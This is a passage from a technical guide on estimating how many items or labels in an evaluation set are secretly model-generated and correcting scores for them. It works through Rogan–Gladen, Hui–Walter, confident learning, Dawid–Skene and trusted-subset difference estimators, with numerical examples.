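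Model-written items can also favour the model that wrote them. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, and scored all three models' translations into English. Averaged over the four languages, each model ranked itself first. The bias was smaller when an independent program did the scoring, so some of it came from the texts and some from the scoring. Xu and colleagues chose languages in which the models write repetitively, and the effect is harder to measure in languages the models know well.

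### Answers written by a relative of the tested model

Wrong answers seem to matter more than the wording or subject of the questions. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write complete benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding. They measured each model's score relative to the group average, which was set at 1. Compared with their relative scores on a human-made benchmark, models gained an average of 0.10 on their own mathematics tests and 0.06 on their own language tests.

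To isolate the effect of wrong answers, Yuan and colleagues kept the human-written questions but used each model's own answers as the key. This change accounted for 67% of the combined bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so it gets credit for a wrong answer that it also put in the key.

A model related to that one can benefit in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. Using strong models' answers as the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the key, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

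Suppose a model wrote the answer key for 100 questions and got ten wrong. The tested model gets 20 questions wrong, including eight of those ten. If it gives the same wrong answer as the key on 60% of the eight, it gains 4.8 points on average. It loses two points on the other two, where its correct answers are marked wrong. Its measured accuracy therefore averages 82.8% instead of 80%. A model that missed the same 20 questions but was more closely related to the key's writer, and matched the key on all eight, would score 86%. A model that answered every question correctly would score only 90%.

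Quality ratings can be biased in a similar way. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied whether model judges favour systems trained on text from the judge or a related model. Its measure of bias averaged 23.6% when the judge had generated the training text, 8.9% when a model from the same series had, and 2.8% when a model from the same family but a different series had. Ratings that a crowd worker secretly copied from a chatbot could therefore favour systems trained on that chatbot's output.

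Answers taken from an unrelated company's model can still share errors with the model being tested. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for company and, where known, design. They recommend using answers known to be correct to measure the error for each pair of judge and tested model.

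## Estimating the share of synthetic items

Several of the corrections above require the contamination rate, which an evaluator can estimate without knowing which items are synthetic. Epidemiologists use a similar method to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If they know how often the test misses the disease and how often it flags healthy people, they can estimate how many people are ill, although they cannot tell which positive results are correct.

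### Correcting the number of flags

Let c be the contamination rate and p the share of supposedly authentic items that a detector flags. This share is the measured false-positive rate from the previous section, so

p = c × sensitivity + (1 − c) × (1 − specificity)

Moving the terms that contain c to one side gives

p + specificity − 1 = c × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Dividing then gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

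c = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 80 of 1,000 items are synthetic and a detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. On average, it flags 72 of the synthetic items and 27.6 of the 920 authentic ones, or 9.96% of the total. Applying the formula to this percentage gives the true rate: (0.0996 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 0.08.

In practice the number of flags varies by chance. If the evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is

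√(p(1 − p)/n) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where n is the number of items. The table compares this detector with one that catches only a tenth of synthetic items.

| | Sensitivity 0.90 | Sensitivity 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share flagged | 9.96% | 3.56% |
| Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Standard error | 0.011 | 0.084 |
| Typical 95% range for the contamination rate | 5.9% to 10.1% | 0% to 24.4% |

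With the weaker detector, the standard error is larger than the 8% rate being estimated, and matching the better detector's precision would take about 59,000 items. Even with that many items, the estimate would be badly wrong if the assumed specificity were off by 0.01. If the true specificity is 0.97, an evaluator who assumed 0.98 would estimate a rate of 19.5%, and one who assumed 0.96 would get a negative number.

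If sensitivity fell to 0.03, the detector would flag synthetic and authentic items equally often. The denominator would be zero, and about 3% of items would be flagged whatever the contamination rate. The method therefore fails as detection approaches chance, as it would for one-word safety ratings.

### Uncertainty about the detector's errors

Evaluators rarely know sensitivity and specificity exactly, and this uncertainty can make a corrected estimate imprecise. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. A separate study had measured the test's sensitivity as 0.941 and its specificity as 0.969. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance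 came from uncertainty about specificity, because the separate study had included only 32 people without HIV.

The same is true of synthetic items when they are rare. If the evaluator in the first example had measured the detector's errors on 100 known synthetic and 100 known authentic items, the standard error would be about 0.021 instead of 0.011. Most of the increase comes from the authentic items, since a small error in the false-positive rate affects the 92% of the set that is authentic.

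Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the estimator to language models that grade other models' answers. They recommend first checking a small pilot sample, such as ten items of each kind, to decide how to divide the remaining effort. In this example, the best division of 200 calibration items would be about 173 authentic and 27 synthetic, which would reduce the standard error to 0.018.

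Lee and colleagues also use an improved formula for the confidence interval. It adds a few imaginary results to each count, which avoids treating a detector as perfect because it made no mistakes in a small sample. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly. If a detector flags 100 of 1,000 test items, and the calibration set has 100 known authentic and 100 known synthetic items, the improved interval is roughly 2% to 12%. With 1,000 known authentic items instead of 100, it is roughly 6% to 11%.

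### Where the error rates come from

Specificity is usually estimated from human text that predates capable language models, but that text has to closely resemble the text being tested. Visokay and colleagues set the open version of Pangram to flag 1% of human text in standard test collections. On web pages archived before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Assuming a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.725 would have led to an estimate that 38% of the mixed-language pages were synthetic, although almost none were.

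Visokay and colleagues checked that these flags were mistakes by running a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged. The false alarms also clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered some of them. An evaluator should therefore take old text from the same sources as the new items and process it the same way.

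Sensitivity is harder to measure because it depends on how people produced the synthetic items, which the evaluator doesn't know. Visokay and colleagues had no labelled AI text from the web, so they relied on test collections. The open detector's sensitivity to English text ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 across collections it had not been trained on. Adding a collection it had been trained on would have raised its combined sensitivity to fully generated text from 0.725 to 0.899, making the estimated share of AI pages about a fifth too low.

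An evaluator who is still collecting items can better estimate how well screening works by planting known synthetic ones. Someone outside the screening team generates them, submits them through the same form as other contributors, and keeps a private list of them. The planted items go through the same formatting, cleaning and checks as the rest, so the share that gets flagged measures the sensitivity of the whole screening process, including any checks on typing and pasting. The evaluator must remove all the planted items before computing any scores so that they don't contaminate the set.

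If the process catches 45 of 50 planted items, its sensitivity to such items is probably between 79% and 96%. That result is weak evidence about other kinds of synthetic item. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) used training reviews written by a single model with one fixed prompting strategy, and acknowledges that real AI-assisted reviews may be harder to separate from human ones. Planted items should therefore come from several models and include edited and deliberately disguised text. For a crowdsourced task, some should come from people the evaluator has paid to do the task with a chatbot's help.

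### Estimating the mixture from word frequencies

Evaluators can also estimate the rate without classifying any individual item. The earlier marker-word formula, β = (q − h) / (m − h), is the Rogan–Gladen estimator with a word as the detector. If an adjective appears in 2% of human-written reviews, 30% of machine-written ones and 5% of a new collection, the machine-written share is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02), or about 11%. This word has a sensitivity of only 0.30, but combining many words gives a much more precise estimate.

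Liang, Izzo and colleagues developed this idea in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) to study peer reviews at AI conferences. They used reviews submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR from 2018 to 2022 as human text. To produce machine text, they gave a language model the papers and the reviewers' instructions and had it write reviews.

They then calculated the share of sentences in each collection that contained each adjective, leaving out technical terms. To find the probability that a person would write a given sentence, they multiplied the human frequencies of the adjectives it contained and the probabilities that the other adjectives would be absent. They did the same with the machine frequencies. This assumes that words occur independently, which isn't true but makes the calculation possible.

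Let P(x) be the human probability of sentence x, Q(x) the machine probability, and α the machine-written share. The probability of seeing x in the mixed collection is

(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)

Maximum likelihood means choosing the α that makes the whole collection most probable. Liang and colleagues took the logarithm of this expression for every sentence, added the results, and found the α with the highest total.

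To test the method, the researchers mixed human and machine reviews in known proportions, from 0% to 25% machine text. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, and within 2.4 points for CoRL, a conference on robot learning. The best method they tried for classifying texts individually was off by up to 6.2 points on ICLR reviews and 11.2 points on the others.

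| Conference | Estimate before ChatGPT | Estimate after ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% (2024) |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% (2023) |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% (2023) |
| EMNLP (language processing) | no data | 16.9% (2023) |

The true share before ChatGPT was close to zero, so the middle column is mostly error. For CoRL, that error is more than a third of the later estimate. Reviews for the Nature group of journals showed no significant increase.

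These figures are shares of sentences, not of reviews. Correcting a human review's spelling and grammar with ChatGPT barely raised the estimate, but having a model expand a reviewer's outline into full prose raised it about as much as generating the review from scratch. The method therefore measures how much of the wording came from a model, so a review's sentences could count as machine text even if the reviewer supplied every criticism.

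### Newer estimates

The word-based method can make much larger errors on a different kind of text. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied it to titles and abstracts of computer-science preprints from 2020 to 2022, when the true share should have been near zero. The method estimated that models had written 1.9% of ordinary research papers and 13.1% of papers that review or comment on a field. Without a correction, they would have exaggerated the difference between the two groups.

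They treated these figures as false-positive rates and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to each group separately. They had no measurement of sensitivity, so they set it to 1, which assumes that the method missed nothing. The resulting estimates are minimums, for the same reason as in the studies that counted excess words. The corrected estimates for 2025 were 28.2% of review papers and 18.9% of others. Pangram, which flagged none of the older papers, flagged 43.3% of review papers and 23.3% of others. Both methods found more AI text in review papers, but their results for those papers differed by 15 percentage points, and that difference is a better guide to the uncertainty than either method's own margin of error.

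*Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) flagged 2,321 of 12,101 abstracts (19.2%) of Japanese research grants from 2026, and almost none from 2022. It also estimated the share separately from word frequencies to check whether the result depended on the detector. For peer reviews, *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, which sells the detector used, that about 21% of ICLR's 2026 reviews were written entirely by models. That share of whole reviews is not directly comparable with the 10.6% of sentences that Liang and colleagues found two years earlier.

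Correcting for false alarms and misses barely changed the estimate of crowd workers' language model use in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, because the two kinds of error largely cancelled out. An evaluator can't count on them cancelling out when synthetic items are rare.

### Two detectors and no known answers

In 1980 Hui and Walter showed how to estimate a test's error rates without any items of known status. Their method needs two tests and two populations, with the condition being tested for more common in one than in the other. For example, an evaluator could run two detectors on essays from two websites and count how many essays from each site were flagged by both detectors, by only one, or by neither.

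If c is the contamination rate at one site, the expected share of its essays that both detectors flag is

c × sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + (1 − c) × (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂)

Similar equations give the shares for the other three outcomes. The four shares must add up to 100%, so each site gives three independent numbers, and the two sites together give six. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two contamination rates. One site alone would give three numbers for five unknowns, and many different answers would fit equally well.

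*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* uses the method and lists its three assumptions. The populations must have different rates, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests must err independently. Independence means that if one detector misses a synthetic essay, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it. The calculation also has a mirror-image solution in which every flagged item is authentic, so the evaluator has to assume that the detectors do better than chance.

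Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose that 20% of one site's essays and 5% of the other's are synthetic, but half of the synthetic essays have gone through a rewriting tool that makes both detectors treat them exactly like human writing. The detectors would then give the same results as if 10% and 2.5% of the essays were synthetic and none were disguised. The Hui–Walter method would estimate those lower rates and fit the data perfectly. The opposite error can occur if both detectors mistake the same formal style for AI writing, because the method may then count authentic formal essays as synthetic.

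Visokay and colleagues made the same independence assumption in their study of the web and tested it. On 1.77 million old English-language pages, their two detectors jointly flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if false alarms were independent. On AI-generated text, however, the detectors' misses were moderately correlated (0.27 in one collection and 0.18 in another, where 0 means no correlation), which biases the estimate of AI text on the web downwards. Misses by Pangram 4 and the open Pangram detector were more strongly correlated (0.35 to 0.56), so the researchers left Pangram 4 out of the calculation.

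Their other detector, Binoculars, scores text by how predictable it is to language models. It caught up to 73% of AI text in test collections but, according to the fitted model, did hardly better than chance on web pages. Most of the evidence therefore came from one detector. The old web pages and labelled test collections compensated for this, but a pure Hui–Walter analysis would not have used them.

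Medical researchers sometimes add terms to the model to account for errors that tests share. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* did so for two blood tests that measure the same biological process. But each added term is another unknown, and two tests in two populations don't provide enough data to estimate any extra unknowns. The paratuberculosis study used four tests, which produce 15 independent numbers even in a single population. An evaluator also has to know which tests are likely to fail together, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains. A text detector and a record of pasting rely on different evidence, so their errors should be more independent than those of two text detectors, although someone who carefully rewrites and retypes a chatbot's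 answer may evade both.

### When the error rates go out of date

Human and machine writing both keep changing, and Schnell compares them to "two moving families" of distributions. A new model may write in a style that the detector misses, which lowers sensitivity. People may also pick up phrases that chatbots use often, which lowers specificity.

The next table shows what happens to the first example if the contamination rate stays at 8% but the evaluator keeps using a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97.

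| What has changed | Share flagged | Estimated contamination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Sensitivity has fallen to 0.50 | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Specificity has fallen to 0.94 | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Both | 9.5% | 7.5% |

In the last row, the two errors almost cancel out, so a steady share of flagged items does not show that the detector still works as it did. A falling share is just as ambiguous. *MELD* (2026) applied a detector to papers from 2016 to 2026 and found that scores levelled off or fell in some fields related to artificial intelligence between January and July 2026. It suggests that models' styles may have changed, rather than that researchers were using them less.

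Evaluators can keep the sensitivity estimate current by planting new synthetic items in every batch, provided the items come from models people currently use. Old human text cannot keep the specificity estimate current, so evaluators also need some recent items from people who wrote under supervision or kept a trustworthy record of their writing process.

Error rates can also differ between groups tested at the same time. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined a language model that graded other models' answers to biology questions. The grader's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. In one biology comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the less accurate model appear better, with high apparent confidence. The correction divides any mismatch in the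 error rates by J, so the resulting error grows as the grader gets worse. An evaluator comparing contamination in student essays and professional articles should therefore measure the detector's error rates on each.

### Reporting a range

When the error rates are themselves in doubt, a single estimate with a narrow margin of error is misleading. Edwards and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation over a range of plausible values. If a detector flags 100 of 1,000 items, the estimated contamination rate could be any of these:

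| Sensitivity | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.97 | Specificity 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 5.9% | 8.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.60 | 9.1% | 12.3% | 15.3% |
| 0.30 | 20.0% | 25.9% | 31.0% |

A specificity of 0.88 would produce a negative contamination rate at any of these sensitivities, so unless chance variation explains the result, that specificity is wrong for this set. But the same 100 flags are consistent with both 5.9% and 31% contamination. Better evidence about sensitivity would narrow that range, while collecting more items would not. An evaluator who has only a reliable specificity of 0.97 can still report a minimum of 7.2% by assuming that the detector catches every synthetic item.

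A Bayesian analysis assigns probabilities to the possible error rates and produces a single range, which depends on the probabilities chosen. In their August 2026 estimate, Visokay and colleagues put the share of web pages containing AI text at 24%, with a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4%. They allow sensitivity to have changed since 2022, but acknowledge that the data cannot separate such a change from a change in the amount of AI text. The separation therefore rests entirely on their starting assumption about sensitivity. For a detector with a sensitivity of 0.725, they assume a 95% probability that the new value is between about 0.62 and 0.81. If newer models have reduced sensitivity below that range, the true share of AI pages could be well above 24.4%.

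A useful report therefore gives the number of items checked and flagged, the sensitivity and specificity with their margins of error, and the source and date of the text used to measure them. Fiedler recommends reporting J as well. Other researchers can then redo the calculation when they have better error rates, or use the top of the range as the maximum share of wrong labels when calculating worst-case scores.

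## Finding and correcting individual wrong labels

An estimated contamination rate indicates how many labels are wrong, but correcting an evaluation set also requires knowing which ones. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly to handle errors by careless or confused annotators. Confident learning compares each label with the item's content, and the Dawid–Skene model compares annotators with one another. Noise-transition correction adjusts a score, or a model's training, for the labels' error rates without changing the labels. All three can fail on synthetic items that look authentic, but verifying a random sample of labels by other means still works.

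### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) presents the method that Northcutt later used to audit ten well-known test sets. The method requires each item's label and a classifier's predicted probability for each class. These predictions must come from a classifier that was not trained on the item, so the evaluator splits the set into, say, four parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the other three. The method produces a count of likely errors of each kind and a list of suspect items.

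Each class has its own threshold, which is the average probability of that class among the items labeled with it. An item counts as a member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If several classes qualify, the item counts as a member of the most likely one. If that class differs from the item's label, the label is a suspected error. Nine invented essays show how this works.

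| Essay | Label | Probability human | Probability AI | Counted as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Human | 0.95 | 0.05 | Human |
| B | Human | 0.90 | 0.10 | Human |
| C | Human | 0.85 | 0.15 | Human |
| D | Human | 0.10 | 0.90 | AI |
| E | Human | 0.60 | 0.40 | Neither |
| F | AI | 0.05 | 0.95 | AI |
| G | AI | 0.10 | 0.90 | AI |
| H | AI | 0.15 | 0.85 | AI |
| I | AI | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |

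The thresholds are 0.68 for human and 0.80 for AI, so only essay D is suspect. One of the four human-labelled essays that reached a threshold appears to be mislabelled. Applying that rate to all five human-labelled essays gives an estimate of 1.25 wrong labels.

Separate thresholds help when wrong labels are common. Suppose people wrote 920 essays and a model wrote 140, but 80 of the model's essays are labelled "human". An ideal classifier trained on these labels would give each of the 140 a 43% probability of being labelled AI, because only 60 of them are. Choosing the more likely label would therefore classify them all as human. The threshold for AI is also 43%, so confident learning finds all 80 mislabelled essays.

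The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class. This assumption is often reasonable for photographs, where an annotator is more likely to call a leopard a jaguar than a bathtub. Under it and a few others, Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones, as long as the classifier's errors never push a probability to the wrong side of a threshold.

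A convincing synthetic essay causes this kind of mistake. If the classifier had given essay D a 0.90 probability of being human, the human threshold would have risen to 0.84, D would have counted as human, and the estimated number of wrong labels would have been zero. Confident learning is in effect a detector trained on the evaluation set's own labels, so the limits on detectors apply to it too. It also needs some items labelled synthetic for comparison, which a collection of supposedly human essays doesn't have. When the labels are answers, it can find a wrong one only if the classifier tends to give the right one a higher probability. If the classifier makes the same mistakes as the model that secretly wrote the answers, confident learning won't find them.

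Even for ordinary photographs, suspected label errors are not always the errors that people notice. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the two on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and found a poor match. An evaluator should therefore check suspected errors rather than relabel them automatically.

### Estimating each annotator's error rates

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a method that doesn't use the content of the items. Medical records inspired the method, which can estimate the error rates of the people who compile a patient's record when nobody knows the patient's true answers. It takes several annotators' labels for the same items and produces a table of error rates for each annotator and a probability for each possible true label of each item.

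The calculation starts with a guess, such as the share of annotators who chose each label. It then alternates between two steps, which *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes. One step treats the current probabilities as if they were the truth and counts how often each annotator disagrees with them. The other uses those error rates to recalculate the probabilities:

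probability of true label c ∝ (share of items in class c) × (product of each annotator's probability of answering as they did if c is true)

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. This procedure is called expectation–maximisation, or EM.

Suppose three raters judge whether a chatbot's replies are unsafe, and half of the replies are. The first rater is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. If the first rater calls a reply unsafe and the others call it safe, multiplying the probabilities of their answers gives 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the reply is unsafe and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is safe. The reply is therefore 80% likely to be unsafe, even though the majority called it safe.

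*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model assumes each annotator behaves the same way throughout and that annotators err independently given the true label. As in the Hui–Walter method, annotators must also do better than chance, because otherwise a solution with the labels swapped would fit equally well. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) gives three common assumptions that rule this out for two-answer questions: that every annotator is right at least half the time, that annotators are right at least half the time on average, or that one particular annotator is right at least half the time.

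These assumptions suit annotators who click carelessly, since random clicks rarely produce the same mistakes, but not items that fool everyone. If five annotators who are each 80% accurate all call an essay human, the model multiplies the odds by four for each vote. Even starting odds then become a 99.9% probability that a person wrote it. But if all five relied on the same misleading feature, such as a few spelling mistakes that a language model had added, their votes carry little more information than one.

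Secret chatbot use can make the results even worse. Suppose four annotators paste two-answer questions into the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, while a fifth works alone and is right 90% of the time. The four always agree, so the model treats their answers as correct and rates them as nearly perfect. If the fifth annotator's errors are unrelated to the chatbot's, that annotator agrees with the chatbot on only 74% of items, so the model gives the most accurate annotator the lowest rating.

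### Adjusting for known error rates

Sometimes an evaluator knows how often labels are wrong but not which ones. In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues studied learning from labels whose error rates depend only on the true class. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that, for two classes, the Dawid–Skene model estimates the same kind of error rates for each annotator. Patrini and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks with many classes in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016).

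With loss correction, a detector can learn the true classes from partly wrong labels. The method adjusts the loss, which is the penalty for a wrong prediction, using a noise-transition matrix, a table giving the probability that an item of each true class receives each label. Suppose a fifth of synthetic essays are labeled "human" and all human essays are labeled correctly. If the detector gives an essay a 30% probability of being synthetic during training, forward correction converts this to a 24% probability of the label "AI" (80% of 30%) and compares that with the label the essay carries.

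The backward correction changes the penalties instead, using the inverse of the matrix. This also works for an evaluation score. Suppose a test set has 900 human essays and 100 synthetic ones, 20 of them mislabeled "human". A detector wrongly flags nine of the human essays and catches 90% of the synthetic ones, whatever their label.

| Label | Detector's verdict | Essays | Ordinary penalty | Corrected penalty |
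| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Not flagged | 893 | 0 | 0 |
| Human | Flagged | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| AI | Flagged | 72 | 0 | −0.25 |
| AI | Not flagged | 8 | 1 | 1.25 |

The ordinary penalties add up to 35 errors, while the corrected ones add up to 19, the true number. The correction works without identifying the 20 mislabelled synthetic essays, because the detector's results on the 80 correctly labelled ones show how it probably treated those 20.

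Now suppose that the 20 mislabeled items are well disguised and the detector misses them all. It makes 37 errors, but the count is 17 with the ordinary penalties and one with the corrected penalties. The correction makes a misleading score much worse because the label errors depend on the items themselves. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* leaves open whether the method could handle such errors.

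The error rates also have to be estimated. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes one usual approach, which is to train a network on the uncorrected labels and estimate the matrix from its predictions. That approach fails on undetectable items for the same reason confident learning does. Patrini and colleagues call the quality of this estimate a key factor, and on a 100-class image dataset with many wrong labels, errors in the estimate removed most of the benefit.

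### Annotators who make the same mistakes

Language models now do much of the labelling that crowd workers once did, both openly and in secret, and their errors are strongly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

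Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding any number of similar models would not raise this figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Unanimous agreement was therefore weak evidence that an answer was correct. All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Across all the pairs in this test, the Dawid–Skene method was slightly less accurate than a simple majority vote (70.7% versus 72.0%), though it was slightly more accurate on another of the four tests.

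Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel of models was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes, and on a test of chatbot replies with definite right answers it was equivalent to 1.99. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. By a rougher estimate, ten human labels were equivalent to four to six independent votes. People who secretly use chatbots to label would probably lose much of this greater independence.

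Choosing models from different companies does little to prevent shared errors. In Kohli's study, the three pairs with the most similar errors each came from two different companies. Kim and colleagues found that an older Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of automated grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at higher effort settings. Shared training could explain this, but so could unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters whose ratings served as the standard.

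A statistical model can allow for errors that judges share. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, dropped the assumption that judges err independently and let each pair agree unusually often. With six language models as judges, this was more accurate than a weighted vote that assumed independence. Accuracy rose from 82% to 90% in deciding whether a passage answered a question, from 72% to 79% in recognising toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% in checking summaries.

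The gain comes from patterns in the votes. In one theoretical example, the judges vote almost as a block on one class of items, usually for the right answer but sometimes for the wrong one, and are more divided on the other class. A method that assumes independence treats a wrong block vote as overwhelming evidence for the wrong answer. A better method recognises the class from the block voting itself, whichever way the judges voted. But if synthetic and authentic essays produce the same pattern of votes, no way of combining the votes can separate them. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a standard measure of disagreement is zero whenever a panel is unanimous, whether it is right or wrong.

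More checks of the same kind do not solve this, because every review may share a bias, such as a preference for longer replies. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that if the bias towards a wrong label is stronger than the reviewers' ability to recognise the truth, a method that assumes the reviews are independent becomes more certain of the wrong label as reviews accumulate.

A method that allows for the bias at least remains uncertain. Suppose that a label starts with an 80% chance of being correct and that there is a 30% chance that the bias is present. If a wrong label with the bias passes inspection exactly as often as a correct label without it, further inspections cannot separate these two explanations. Confidence in a wrong label supported by the bias then settles at

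(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.90

and stays there after any number of further inspections. Getting a fresh label, instead of another opinion on the existing one, helps only if the bias affects it differently. These proofs assume that the strength of the bias is known, which it rarely is, but the practical conclusion doesn't depend on the exact strength: the evaluator needs a different kind of evidence.

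### Auditing a trusted subset

An evaluator can often get evidence other than inspection for only some items. A trusted subset is a random sample of the evaluation set whose labels rest on such evidence. The evaluator can use it to measure how much the untrusted labels distort the score, without assuming why they are wrong.

Suppose a system's answers match the unverified labels on 90% of 2,000 items. The evaluator verifies the labels of 400 randomly chosen items and rescores the system on those items.

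| Result with the cheap label | Result with the trusted label | Audited items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 344 |
| Right | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 36 |

On these 400 items, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.87. The evaluator applies the same change to the whole set:

corrected score = score on all items with cheap labels + average change on audited items = 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87

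Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to many other quantities, using a machine-learning model's predictions as the cheap labels.

The trusted labels changed the result on 20 of the 400 items, or 5%. Each change is +1 or −1, so the variance of the change is 0.05 − 0.03² = 0.0491, and the standard error of the correction is √(0.0491/400), or about 0.011. The corrected score is therefore probably between 0.85 and 0.89. If the 2,000 items are treated as a sample from a larger population, the standard error must also include their sampling variation, which raises it to about 0.013 under the formula of Angelopoulos and colleagues.

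The evaluator could instead ignore the cheap labels and report only the score on the 400 items with trusted labels, but that score would have a standard error of about 0.017. The difference estimator has a smaller standard error because it removes some of the variation that comes from which items were audited. If the audited items had happened to be hard, with scores of 0.88 on the cheap labels and 0.85 on the trusted ones, the change would still have been −0.03 and the corrected score 0.87.

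If the cheap labels are very poor, using them can make the estimate less precise than one from the trusted items alone. The remedy is to multiply the results from the cheap labels by a weight between 0, which ignores them, and 1, which uses them fully. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and a well-chosen one makes it at least as precise as one from the trusted items alone.

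The Rogan–Gladen formula can also correct a score, using the labels' sensitivity and specificity. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared it with the weighted difference estimator on people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies. A language model supplied the labels to be corrected, and people's actual choices for a tenth of the pairs served as the trusted labels. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were on average 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is almost useless for a share between 0 and 1. The weighted difference estimator's intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

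The difference estimator depends more than the Rogan–Gladen estimator on the audited items being a random sample. Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the audited items have a different mix of right and wrong answers from the rest, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays correct if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. An evaluator who controls the audit can avoid this bias by drawing the sample at random, but one who has to rely on whichever contributors kept their drafts can't.

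For the same reason, the evaluator can't audit only the items that a detector or confident learning marks as suspect, but can check all of those and a random sample of the rest. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 items are suspect, and that the check finds wrong labels on 30 of them and on six of 300 sampled from the rest. At that rate, the 1,900 other items have about 38 wrong labels, so the total is about 68, more than half of which the evaluator would have missed by checking only the suspects.

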